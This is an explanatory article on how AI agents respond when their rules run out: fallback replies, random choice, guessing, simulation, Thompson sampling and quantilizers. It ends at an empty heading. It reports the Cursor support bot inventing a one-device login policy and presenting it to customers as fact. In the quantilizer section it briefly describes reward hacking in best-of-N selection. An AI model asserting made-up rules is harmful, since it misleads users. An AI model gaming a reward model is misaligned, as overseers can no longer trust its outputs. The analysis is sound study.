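# Random sampling, simulation and fallback outputs in AI agents under uncertainty

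## What an agent can do when its rules run out

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. Most current agents run on a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next, and they act by calling tools such as a search engine or a database. No designer can foresee every situation an agent will meet, so eventually its instructions and data will not settle what it should do. The agent can then pick an option at random, simulate where each option leads, guess, fall back on a fixed reply, ask somebody, or stop. Some of these methods produce sound decisions, but others produce fluent, unsupported answers, and users often cannot tell which they have received.

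In April 2025, a support bot for Cursor, a coding assistant from the start-up Anysphere, invented a login policy when customers asked why switching between devices logged them out. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported that the bot's emails, signed "Sam", described the logouts as "expected behavior" under the new policy. According to eWeek, the email presented "one device per subscription" as a core security feature. Michael Truell, a cofounder, then wrote on Reddit that customers were free to use several machines and that the company was still investigating whether a recent change to session security had caused the logouts. The likely cause was a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. It arose on slow connections and created unwanted sessions, according to the report from The Register that Slashdot's *Cursor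 AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reproduces.

Truell was still investigating the cause after the bot replied, so it probably wasn't written down anywhere the bot could have looked. The best answer the bot could have given was that the cause wasn't known yet.

Goldman's article also mentions Air Canada's chatbot. People often cite the two cases together, but the failures occurred at different points. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death in November 2022. According to the chatbot's reply, customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to an Air Canada web page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, applied within the 90 days and did not get the discount. British Columbia's Civil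 Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. It rejected Air Canada's argument that the airline could not be liable for what its chatbot told people.

Air Canada had a rule, and its chatbot misreported it. Comparing the reply with the linked page would have exposed the error. At Cursor, the same comparison would have found no page, and the bot would have needed some way to treat that absence as a reason not to answer. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was running, so the case isn't evidence about language models in particular. A person could have typed the wrong sentence into a script years earlier.

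### Rules, policies and the gaps between them

A *rule* ties a condition to an action or a conclusion, such as "if the customer bought the item less than thirty days ago, refund it." An agent's *policy* is the whole mapping from what it observes to what it does. (By these definitions, the login policy that Sam invented is a rule.) A deterministic policy always returns the same action for the same observation. A stochastic policy gives each available action a probability, which textbooks write as π(a | o) for action *a* given observation *o*, and these probabilities add up to 1. *Sampling* means drawing an outcome at random from a probability distribution, so an agent with a stochastic policy acts by sampling from its action probabilities.

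A *fallback output* is whatever a system produces when its normal way of reaching an answer has failed. The term covers an accurate error message as well as an invented login rule. Sam's email was also an *ungrounded output*, a statement that the evidence available to the system does not support. The press called it a *hallucination*, the usual word for a plausible but false statement from a language model. A lucky guess is ungrounded but not a hallucination, because it is true.

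A *rule gap* is a situation that the rules do not settle. A shop's returns desk can face three kinds. No rule matches when a customer returns a mug that came free with a coffee machine, because the shop has rules only for goods that customers paid for. Two rules conflict when a customer returns an unopened box of painkillers, because one rule accepts any unopened item and another forbids the return of medicines. A needed fact is missing when a customer returns a kettle without a receipt, because the thirty-day rule applies to kettles but nobody can establish when the customer bought this one.

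Each of these problems needs a different remedy. A search through the till records may recover the date of the kettle. No fact about the free mug would settle the matter, so somebody with authority has to extend the rules. For the painkillers, somebody has to rank the two conflicting rules. A clerk who tosses a coin is treating them as equally good options, when the shop almost certainly wants the medicines rule to take precedence. Cursor's bot was missing a fact, the cause of the logouts, and it output a made-up rule instead.

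### How older programs met a gap

Programs built from explicit rules ran into these problems early, and one of the most famous had a way to handle each kind of gap in its rules. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that held typed conversations by scanning each message for keywords. Each keyword had templates for splitting the sentence into pieces and rules for reassembling the pieces into a reply. The program could thus turn "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you" without understanding what hating is.

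When a sentence contained more than one keyword, Weizenbaum's ELIZA responded to the one with the higher rank. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" can trigger a reply. Weizenbaum suggested ranking "everybody" higher because he thought people who speak in universals usually have a particular person or event in mind. The program could then ask whom the user was thinking of.

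When a message contained no keyword, ELIZA had two fallbacks. The simpler was a list of remarks that would fit anywhere, stored in the script under a reserved entry named NONE. The script that Weizenbaum printed has four, including "Please go on" and "I am not sure I understand you fully", and the program used them in order before repeating any. The other fallback used a memory. Whenever "my" was the top-ranking keyword in a message, ELIZA picked one of four phrasings at random, recast the user's sentence in it and stored the result in a queue. When a later message had no keywords, ELIZA could output the oldest stored sentence. In the published conversation, the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA's reply is a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here, which she had mentioned at the start of the session. ELIZA returned to this detail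 because "Bullies" matched no keyword, although the reply looks like insight.

Weizenbaum chose a setting for ELIZA in which its missing knowledge would not show. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist is free to "assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a purpose in asking. Weizenbaum made clear that the user, not the program, supplied the knowledge and reasoning, and he reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Still, ELIZA's fallbacks did limited damage because they asserted almost nothing. A reply such as "Please go on" cannot be false in the way that Sam's email was.

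*ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), an account of getting ELIZA's original code running again, describes a less graceful fallback. The recovered program reproduced the 1966 conversation except in two places. It does not support one form of rule that the published script uses, and when it reached such a rule it printed "= DIT", a raw fragment of the script that no user would mistake for an answer.

When its rules don't settle what to do next, Soar, which researchers have developed since the early 1980s, treats the gap as a new problem to solve. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a general framework for modelling thought as problem solving. Its rules propose candidate steps, called operators, and attach preferences to them. In the water-jug puzzle that *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses as an example, the operators are filling, emptying and pouring, and rules mark them as acceptable, better or worse. If the preferences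 single out one operator, Soar applies it. If they produce a tie, a conflict, a rejection or no choice at all, Soar creates an impasse, which *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) calls a typed impasse. The impasse opens a substate, a sub-problem whose goal is to resolve the deadlock. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) notes that the substate includes a record of the impasse's type, so later rules can respond differently to a tie and to an empty list of candidates.

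Inside the substate, Soar runs the same decision cycle, and if it gets stuck again, it opens a further substate, in theory without limit. According to *Emotions are Recognized Patterns of Cognitive Operations in Closed Control Loops* (2025), the search there can draw on planning, stored memories and interaction with the outside environment. Once the search finds an action, a learning mechanism called chunking compiles the work into a new rule that Soar keeps, so it should not need to repeat the search for the same gap.

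Soar picks an operator at random only when a rule has marked the candidates as indifferent, meaning that any of them will do. If the candidates tie and no rule has marked them indifferent, Soar declares an impasse and opens a substate to look for a reason to prefer one. Random choice therefore requires knowledge that the choice does not matter.

Some rule-based systems are worse at recording gaps in their rules. ACT-R, another long-standing cognitive architecture, selects a single rule based on how well it matches the current situation and on a learned measure of its usefulness. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* notes that ACT-R does not report the status of that selection in any of the buffers that its rules read. Explicit rules make it possible to record a gap, but designers still have to build in a way to do it.

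Expert systems, the commercial hope of AI in the 1980s, show a further limit. Their builders interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. Critics called the results brittle, because a program that performed well inside its field could fail abruptly just outside it. Sometimes no rule fired, which a rule system can detect. False matches were worse, because a rule system can't detect that its conditions were met by something its builders never had in mind. Suppose someone consults a program for skin diseases about a rusty car and truthfully answers that it has spots, that they are reddish-brown and that they are spreading. The rules fire, and the program returns a diagnosis without detecting that a car has no skin.

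### Why a language model always has something to say

With that qualification, language models differ sharply from ELIZA. ELIZA kept a list of the keywords it had found, and the program could branch when that list was empty. A language model computes, at every step, a probability for each token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software then selects one token and repeats the process. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the question was, so some continuation is always available, and no value in the calculation means "nothing matched". A model can learn to decline to answer, but "I don't know" is then one more continuation, which must be selected over fluent alternatives that resemble the answers to many similar questions.

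Marcus Merrell of the testing firm Sauce Labs told The Register, in a comment quoted by eWeek, that Cursor's bot had two problems, hallucination and non-deterministic results. These are separate faults, so randomness should not get all the blame. A bot that always chose its most probable token would have no randomness in that step, but it could still tell every customer about the same imaginary policy. The Register wrote that "some folks" got the reply. If more than one person did, a single unlucky draw is a poor explanation.

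In *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers*, Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen (2024) tested in a small experiment how well neural networks learn to recognise that no rule matches. They generated artificial ELIZA conversations, using the 26 letters of the alphabet as words, and trained small, eight-layer transformers on them. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. To separate choosing the right rule from carrying it out, they scored the first two words of each reply, which were unique to each rule. The networks soon chose the right rule almost perfectly in nearly every category. The exception was the default reply, which ELIZA gives when the input matches no template and the memory queue is empty. A plausible reason is that a network can detect a match from a pattern in the input, but has to rule out every template to establish that there is no match.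 These were toy models trained on correct examples of the default, so the result is weak evidence about how often a large commercial model will fail to notice that no rule applies. It does suggest that networks have to learn to recognise such cases, and that this can be harder than learning the rules themselves.

The software around a model can detect some gaps in its rules. For example, if a search of the company's policy documents returns nothing, an ordinary program can keep the model from answering. Like the rules themselves, though, these checks cover only the cases that someone anticipated.

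### The possible responses

A system with a gap in its rules will respond in one of a few ways, whether or not it detects the gap. The question Cursor's customers were asking, why they kept getting logged out, can illustrate these responses.

- A fixed default is a reply or action that the designer wrote in advance, and it is predictable but can be useless: one Cursor customer told Goldman that support had sent her the same canned response several times without solving her problem.
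- A random pick draws one option without ranking them, which suits Soar's indifferent operators and does not suit the cause of a logout, where a draw from the candidate causes has no tendency to land on the true one.
- Simulation runs each option forward in some model of the world and compares the results, so an engineer might replay logins over a slow connection and see which change stops the failures.
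- A guess commits to the answer that looks likeliest on partial evidence, and it may well be right; Sam's email would have done much less harm had it offered the one-device rule as a guess.
- A question goes to whoever might hold the missing fact, and the bot could have asked each customer which devices and what kind of connection they were using.
- A hand-over passes the case to a person, a route that Cursor seems to have had available, since Truell described its AI-assisted replies as the "first filter" for email support.
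- Stopping leaves the task undone, which costs little in an email exchange and possibly a great deal when an agent has already sent one half of a pair of payments.

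## When it makes sense to choose at random

Soar picks at random only when it has been told that the choice doesn't matter. Philosophers have argued about such choices for centuries, usually using the example of Buridan's ass, a donkey exactly midway between two identical piles of hay. It has no reason to prefer either pile, so if it acts only on reasons, it starves. Some philosophers deny that a perfect tie can occur. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, names Leibniz as one of them. On this view, some difference always exists, and further thought will find it.

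Otto Neurath, a social scientist who later became a leading member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, argued in a 1913 talk in Vienna that searching for a deciding reason could itself be irrational. He started from Descartes's advice that travellers lost in a forest should walk in one direction and keep to it, even if they chose it by chance. Descartes expected the travellers to get out, but according to Poettinger, Neurath thought that people never leave the forest, because every decision involves some uncertainty. As Stoeltzner (2001) explains in *An Auxiliary Motive for Buridan's Ass*, Neurath held that when several options are equally rational, a rational person admits it and settles the matter by an "auxiliary motive", ultimately a coin toss. He called the refusal to admit it pseudorationalism. According to *Otto Neurath 1913–1915* (2001), an auxiliary motive is any procedure that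 adds no new content to the question, so votes, instinct and analogies can also serve as one.

The usual names for the distinction between choosing and picking come from "Picking and Choosing" (1977), by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. People choose when they decide for reasons, and they pick when they are strictly indifferent between the alternatives. Ullmann-Margalit's example of picking is a shopper facing a row of Campbell's soup cans, who has a reason to take a can but no reason to take any particular one.

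Picking does not have to be random. The shopper can take the nearest can, and a program can take the first item on its list. Icard points out that standard decision theory accepts any way of breaking a tie. Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, argues that a coin has a psychological benefit that other tie-breakers lack. That benefit is a reason for people to toss coins, but probably not for software to do so.

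### Why a lottery cannot beat the best option

Decision theory has a short argument against choosing at random when an agent must pick one of several acts without knowing which state the world is in, unless the best acts are tied.

1. The agent can give each possible state *s* a probability p(s), and each act *a* a utility U(a, s), a number for how good the result would be in that state.
2. The value of an act is its expected utility, EU(a) = Σ p(s) U(a, s), which is the average of its utilities weighted by the probabilities of the states.
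3. A lottery that selects act a₁ with probability r₁, act a₂ with probability r₂ and so on has the expected utility r₁EU(a₁) + r₂EU(a₂) + …, because the draw does not change the state of the world.
4. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it.

No lottery over acts has a higher expected utility than the best single act. Icard's example is a driver who approaches a stop sign at an empty junction and wonders whether a patrol officer is watching. Suppose that the chance of an officer is 0.1, a ticket lowers the driver's utility by 20 units and stopping lowers it by 1. Driving through then lowers it by 2 on average, so tossing a fair coin to decide lowers it by 1.5 on average, which is worse than stopping.

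The argument assumes that the agent knows the probabilities, that nobody anticipates its choice, that it remembers what it has already done, and that it has nothing to learn from the result. For real agents, at least one of these assumptions is often false.

### Unknown probabilities

An agent that has no probabilities for the states can't calculate expected utilities, but it can still compare worst cases, and choosing at random can have the better worst case. *The Power of Noise* mentions quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists. Quicksort picks one item as a pivot, separates the items that belong before it from those that belong after it, and repeats the process on each part. If the program always picks the first item, a list that is already in order is a worst case, because every split leaves one part empty. Sorting 1,000 items then takes 499,500 comparisons. A program that picks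 its pivots at random needs about 11,000 on average, whatever the list's initial order. Any rule that always takes the pivot from the same position is slow on some list, but random pivots sort every list quickly in most runs.

If the programmer knew which lists would arrive, a fixed rule suited to them would do at least as well as a random pivot. The random pivot protects against structure nobody foresaw. Medical researchers use a similar argument for assigning patients to treatments at random, because they cannot list every trait that might affect recovery. For the traits they do know about, random assignment is worse than dividing patients deliberately. Icard imagines a trial with four participants, two of whom have a trait that might affect the outcome. A researcher who drew two names from a hat would put both of those people in the same group one time in three, even though she could have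 put one in each.

### Opponents

A penalty kick in football is a version of a game called matching pennies. The goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the kicker aims for, and the kicker wants the goalkeeper to dive the other way. For simplicity, suppose the kicker always scores if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way and never scores otherwise.

A kicker who always goes left will never score against a goalkeeper who knows this. If the kicker goes left with probability *p*, a goalkeeper who dives left concedes with probability 1 − *p*, and one who dives right concedes with probability *p*. A goalkeeper who knows *p* picks the dive with the lower probability of conceding. At *p* = 0.6 the kicker scores 40% of the time, and at *p* = 0.5 the kicker scores half the time whatever the goalkeeper does. No other value of *p* guarantees as much. The same reasoning leads the goalkeeper to dive left or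 right with equal probability. These randomised strategies, called *mixed strategies* in game theory, form the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own.

This exception depends on how well the opponent can predict the agent. If the kicker knows that this goalkeeper dives left 60% of the time, the argument against randomising applies again, and always kicking right scores 60%. Even in equilibrium, when the goalkeeper dives each way half the time, kicking left, kicking right and tossing a coin all score 50%, so the kicker has no positive reason to toss the coin. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, reviews several ways to justify randomising and concludes that it is hard to make sense of without accepting difficult consequences. The most practical defence is that randomising protects a player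 against being outwitted. A kicker who has half a second to decide, and who suspects that the goalkeeper is better at predicting people, can still be sure of an even chance by tossing a coin.

An unpredictable strategy also needs a source of randomness. People who try to write down random sequences produce too few long runs of the same item. Icard describes an experiment by Rapoport and Budescu in which people randomised much better when they played for money against an opponent, producing sequences that passed fairly strict statistical tests. Whether a language model can randomise when asked is a separate question.

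### Choices that the agent can learn from

When an agent will face the same choice many times, each attempt yields both a result and information. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent with three actions, each of which either succeeds or fails. The agent has tried the first action 1,000 times with 600 successes, the second 1,000 times with 400, and the third only five times with two. A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the best record, will stick to the first action and probably never find out whether the third is better.

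A common remedy is to act greedily most of the time and pick uniformly at random otherwise. This wastes effort because the agent tries the second action as often as the third, even though 1,000 trials have all but ruled out the second. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, explores more selectively. The agent represents its beliefs about each action's success rate as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Each curve starts as Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally likely. Each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β. The curve's mean is α/(α + β), and the curve narrows as results accumulate.

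After the trials above, the agent's beliefs about the first action are Beta(601, 401), a narrow peak around 0.6. Its beliefs about the third are Beta(3, 4), a broad hump with a mean of 0.43. One round of Thompson sampling goes as follows.

1. The agent draws one success rate at random from each curve. Suppose it draws 0.59 for the first action and 0.66 for the third. (The curve for the second action peaks sharply at 0.4, so its draw will almost never win.)
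2. It takes the action with the highest draw, here the third.
3. It observes the result and updates that action's curve. A failure changes Beta(3, 4) to Beta(3, 5), and a success changes it to Beta(4, 4).

The agent picks the third action about 18% of the time, which is also the probability, given its evidence so far, that this action is the best of the three. (Russo and colleagues also list Beta(4, 6) for this action, which would give about 10%.) After one more failure the share falls to about 10%, and after one more success it rises to about 29%. The agent thus tries each action about as often as that action is likely to be the best, and it stops trying actions that are clearly worse. It draws a plausible success rate for each action; drawing a single success or failure instead would be a different and much noisier method.

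Theorists measure methods such as Thompson sampling by their regret, the reward an agent loses compared with one that took the best action every time. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives an upper bound on the expected regret of Thompson sampling that grows in proportion to √(KT ln T), for K actions and T rounds. Going from 1,000 rounds to 100,000 multiplies this bound by only about 13, and the expected average loss per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

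Learning is a weaker exception than it looks. An agent with a full set of prior beliefs could in principle work out every sequence of actions and results in advance and follow the best plan, which need not involve randomness. The physicist E. T. Jaynes maintained that every randomised method has a better non-random counterpart that takes more thinking. But exact planning of this kind quickly becomes infeasible as problems grow, and Thompson sampling works well as a substitute that takes less computation. The case for Thompson sampling also depends on there being later rounds and on the agent learning how each attempt went. On the last round, the agent should take the action that looks best.

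### Agents that cannot remember

Limited memory gives a stronger reason to randomise, because the agent may be unable to carry out the best plan. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes an absent-minded driver planning his trip home. The second motorway exit takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and passing both exits leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

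He cannot follow the plan "continue, then exit", because he has to do the same thing at both junctions. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. Now let him exit with probability *q* at each junction, with a fresh draw each time. He reaches home with probability (1 − q)q and the motel with probability (1 − q)², so his expected payoff is

4(1 − q)q + (1 − q)² = 1 + 2q − 3q².

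A fair coin gives an expected payoff of 1.25, and the best exit probability, q = 1/3, gives 4/3. The driver must make a new draw at each junction. If he tossed a coin once in the bar and followed the result at both junctions, he would get the average of 0 and 1, which is worse than always continuing. As in the original argument, a single draw at the outset only mixes the fixed plans. Repeated draws help because they can produce a sequence (continue, then exit) that neither fixed plan contains.

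Piccione and Rubinstein thought the case paradoxical because the driver seems to have reason to change his mind on the road. If he has decided always to continue, then on reaching a junction he should think it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now looks worth 2, twice what his plan offers. They found a similar conflict with the best random plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations when planning and when driving differ but do not conflict. The calculation supports them if the driver treats himself as choosing only at the present junction. Under the plan with q = 1/3, a junction he reaches is the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. Exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first junction, if he follows the plan at the next, and 1 at the second, which also averages 1.6,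 so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older reading of the driver as an organisation whose many agents all follow the same simple instructions. Several copies of one program that cannot communicate with each other are in much the same position, so the model is less odd than it seems.

Icard extends the stop-sign example to make the same point. A driver will meet 35 signs, and each stop wears the car more than the last, so that *K* stops cost 1.1ᴷ in total. The best plan is to stop 32 times and drive through three times, at an expected cost of about 27.1, but a driver who cannot count past stops cannot follow it. Always stopping costs 28.1. Driving through each sign with probability 0.1 costs about 27.4 on average, which recovers most of the difference without any memory.

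### Randomness as a limit on harm

All of these cases take the agent's utility function as given. In practice the designers write it, and they may leave something out. An agent told to make money on the stock market might find that the most profitable strategy causes a crash, which the designers did not think to forbid. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers for this situation in a paper presented in 2016. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, summarises the idea in its announcement *New paper* (2015).

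A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ, which gives each action a probability, for example the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top actions whose base probabilities add up to *q*, and draws one of them at random in proportion to those probabilities. With *q* = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches 0 it acts more like a maximizer, which always takes the top-ranked action.

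The safety guarantee takes two steps to derive. Every action the quantilizer keeps has its probability divided by q, so that the total is again 1, and every other action drops to zero. The quantilizer's probability P(a) for any action is therefore at most γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm that an action does, which may be anything from zero upwards. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

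Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a).

So the expected harm is at most 1/q times the harm of acting from the base distribution.

If one action in 1,000 drawn from the base distribution is harmful and q = 0.1, the quantilizer takes a harmful action with probability at most 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. For example, if there are 10,000 equally likely actions and ten are harmful, the quantilizer draws at random from the 1,000 that its utility function ranks highest. At worst, all ten harmful actions are among those 1,000, and it picks one of them 1% of the time. A maximizer would take a harmful action every time if one ranked first. The main attraction of the method is that the designers don't need to know which actions are harmful, or why. The drawback is lower performance, since the quantilizer usually doesn't choose the highest-ranked action.

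The same bound, with N in place of 1/q, applies to best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and the highest-scoring one is used. Any given response is at most N times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that this selection goes wrong when the scores are accurate only for typical responses, because a larger N produces more unusual responses, including some bad ones that score well. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "hacking threshold", beyond which harder selection lowers the true quality instead of improving it. A designer who sets q or N faces this trade-off, usually without knowing where the threshold lies.

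The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If 5% of the actions in the base distribution are harmful, the bound for q = 0.1 is 50%, which offers little protection. *When to use quantilization* defends using human behaviour as the base on the grounds that a teacher may forget to list some failures in the reward function, but ought not to leave out mistakes they make often. This argument covers familiar mistakes better than situations no person has faced, where an agent is most likely to have no rule to follow.

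Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. At a harm rate of 1% per choice, an agent that makes 100 independent choices has a 63% chance of doing harm at least once, against about 10% for the base distribution. The increase can be larger when harm requires several steps. Suppose that a disaster takes three particular actions in a row, each with a base probability of 1 in 100, for a combined probability of one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make each step ten times as likely, which raises the probability of the disaster to one in a thousand. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of choices, but it assumes that the costs are independent, and that assumption looks doubtful for a disaster built up over several steps.

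### Picking an option and guessing a fact

The justifications above all concern what to do. There is much less reason to answer a question of fact at random. *Lawful Uncertainty* quotes an experiment in which people earned a nickel each time they correctly predicted which of two events would come next, over 1,000 trials. They predicted the more common event 76% of the time. If that event came up 70% of the time and the order was random, this mixture would be right about 60% of the time, while always predicting the common event would be right 70% of the time. Nobody was trying to outwit the subjects, and their guesses had no effect on what they saw, so randomising only lost them money.

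An agent that picks an answer at random, weighted by its own beliefs, makes the same mistake. Suppose Cursor's support bot had assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possible causes of the logouts. A random draw would name the true cause with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Naming the most likely cause would be right half the time, though to be honest the bot would still have to say it was guessing.

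When two explanations are equally likely, tossing a coin is no worse than any other way of guessing between them. This resembles the case of Buridan's donkey, except that the donkey's two piles of hay are equally good, while one explanation may be true and the other false, which matters to the person who receives the answer. Neurath's auxiliary motive can settle the choice between piles of hay, but it provides no evidence about which explanation is true. An engineer with two equally likely causes of a fault can reasonably toss a coin to decide which one to test first, but not to decide which one to report to customers as the cause.

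## Simulating the outcomes of each option

The engineer can flip a coin to decide which cause to test first, but she still has to run the test, for example by replaying logins over a slow connection. An agent can similarly test its options by simulating them. It needs a model of what each option leads to and a way to score the results, but it doesn't need a rule that specifies the best option in advance.

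Suppose an agent is driving to an airport and can take a bridge or a tunnel. The expected utility of each route is an average over every state the traffic might be in, but accidents, roadworks and weather combine in too many ways to list. *Monte Carlo estimation* averages over a random sample of these states instead.

1. The agent draws one morning's traffic at random from its model of the city.
2. It simulates the drive over the bridge in that traffic and scores 1 if the car arrives in time, 0 if not. This single simulated run is a *rollout*.
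3. It repeats the first two steps *n* times and averages the scores.
4. It does the same for the tunnel and takes the route with the higher average.

### How many rollouts are enough

Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe number of rollouts. If the scores are independent and lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average misses the true mean by ε or more is at most

2e^(−2nε²).

For an error within 0.05 at 95% confidence, the agent needs 2e^(−0.005n) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(40)/0.005 ≈ 737.8, or 738 rollouts for each route. Halving the permitted error to 0.025 takes four times as many. The number does not depend on how complicated the traffic is, which is a major advantage of the method. It is also a conservative number, because the inequality covers every possible distribution of scores. By the usual normal approximation, about 385 rollouts are enough for an event with a 50% chance, and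 about 73 for one that happens 95% of the time.

To choose a route, the agent only has to know which one is better. Suppose the bridge is faster in 60% of simulated mornings. An agent that simulates one morning picks the bridge 60% of the time. Taking a majority vote over three mornings raises this to 64.8%, over five to 68.3%, and over 101 to about 98%.

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) examines how much a decision-maker loses by stopping early. The tunnel is faster on 40% of mornings, so even an agent that knows the bridge is the better bet can be right at most 60% of the time. If *p* is the probability that the better bet is right, and *q* is the probability that the majority of samples favours it, the agent is right with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). In this example, the agent is right 52% of the time with one sample and 54% with five.

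One sample helps more when the odds are less even. If all values of *p* are equally likely, the same formula gives an accuracy of 50% for a blind guess, 66.7% for a decision from one sample, 70% from three and 71.4% from five. Unlimited samples would give 75%, so the first sample provides two-thirds of the improvement possible from sampling.

Samples also take time. Vul and colleagues imagine someone with 100 seconds to make decisions that take one second each and pay $1 when right. Guessing earns $50 on average. If the person takes a one-second sample before each decision, they can make only 50 decisions, so even a perfect record would earn $50, no more than guessing. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, one sample per decision is best when acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling.

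This is compatible with the earlier finding that people lose money when they match their guesses to the odds. Deciding from one sample is that kind of matching, and it is worthwhile only when further samples would take more effort than the improvement justifies. Vul and colleagues used subjects' choices in 25 published experiments on matching to estimate how many samples each decision was based on. The estimate was higher where more money was at stake, with a correlation of 0.61. That fits the theory, though the experiments differed in many other ways and nobody observed the samples directly.

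The argument for using few samples fails when a rare outcome is catastrophic. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers. Five samples contain no bullet 40% of the time, and an agent relying on them would see no risk in pulling the trigger. If a command wipes a database in one case out of 100, an agent would need 299 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing the accident at least once. Vul and colleagues suggest sampling high-stakes states more often than their probability warrants, which works only if the agent's model includes those states.

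### Searching a tree of moves

Unlike a drive to the airport, which involves one choice, a board game involves dozens, each of which depends on the opponent's reply to the last one. *Monte Carlo tree search* spreads its rollouts over the tree of possible moves and replies. Each round has four steps.

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in its tree until it reaches a position with an untried move.
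2. Expansion: it adds one untried move to the tree.
3. Simulation: it plays the game from there to the end, in the simplest version by choosing random moves for both sides.
4. Backpropagation: it adds the result to the record of every move on the path it followed.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most rollouts.

The selection step has to divide effort between moves that have done well and moves that the program has barely tried, the same problem that Thompson sampling addresses. In 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced a rule called UCT for this step. The program picks the move with the highest value of

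w/n + c√(ln N / n),

where *w* is the number of wins recorded for the move, *n* the number of rollouts through it and *N* the number through the position it starts from. The constant *c* is √2 in theory, and programmers usually tune it. The first term favours moves with a good record, and the second is a bonus for moves with few rollouts. Here is one selection after 20 rollouts.

| Move | Wins / rollouts | Win rate | Bonus | Total |
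|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 / 10 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| B | 5 / 8 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.49 |
| C | 1 / 2 | 0.50 | 1.73 | 2.23 |

The program tries C, although C has the worst record, because two rollouts are too few to judge it by. If C loses this rollout and the next one, its total falls to 1.49, B's rises to 1.50, and the program tries B next. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the method's estimates approach the right values as the rollouts accumulate, both for games of limited length and for longer problems in which later rewards count for less.

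Random playouts are useful when nobody has a good rule for evaluating an unfinished game. A chess program can count the pieces, but programmers struggled for decades to write an equally simple rule for Go. It is easy to determine who has won a finished game of Go, however, so a program can roughly score an earlier position by playing from it to the end many times. By 2008 a program using this method had reached master level on a small board. AlphaGo, which beat a professional player on the full board in October 2015, combined tree search with neural networks. Its successor AlphaZero replaced the playouts with a network's evaluation.

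A random opponent is a weak one, however. Suppose a move looks strong but has one crushing reply among 30 legal ones. A random playout picks that reply about once in 30 tries, so the move's early record will look excellent. If the program has enough time, the selection step at the opponent's turn will choose the crushing reply more and more often as the tree grows, and the move's record will become accurate.

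### Maven

The Scrabble program Maven, which Brian Sheppard created in 1986, uses simulation to choose plays without searching a deep tree. The idea came from Ron Tiekert, a human champion who studied positions by playing them out dozens of times and tabulating the results. Maven lists the legal plays and picks out the most promising with quick rules of thumb. For each of these, it draws random tiles for the opponent, plays a short way ahead and records the difference in points. According to *Scrabble*, each trial covers two to four turns, and Maven chooses the play with the highest average difference.

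Sheppard saw little benefit in simulating more than two turns ahead. Players replace their letters so quickly that a play's effect soon fades, while a longer simulation takes more time and adds more random variation to the score. Giving extra trials to the plays that were doing well helped more. Maven defeated Adam Logan, one of the world's top players, at an exhibition in 1998. *World-championship-caliber Scrabble* (Sheppard, 2002) describes Maven as the first program to show in play against humans that computers had overtaken the strongest human players.

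Maven's simulated draws came from very nearly the right distribution because the rules of Scrabble list the number of tiles of each letter. The opponent's rack isn't quite random, because a good player keeps good letters. Most agents have no comparable table of frequencies for the situations they face.

### Errors in the simulator

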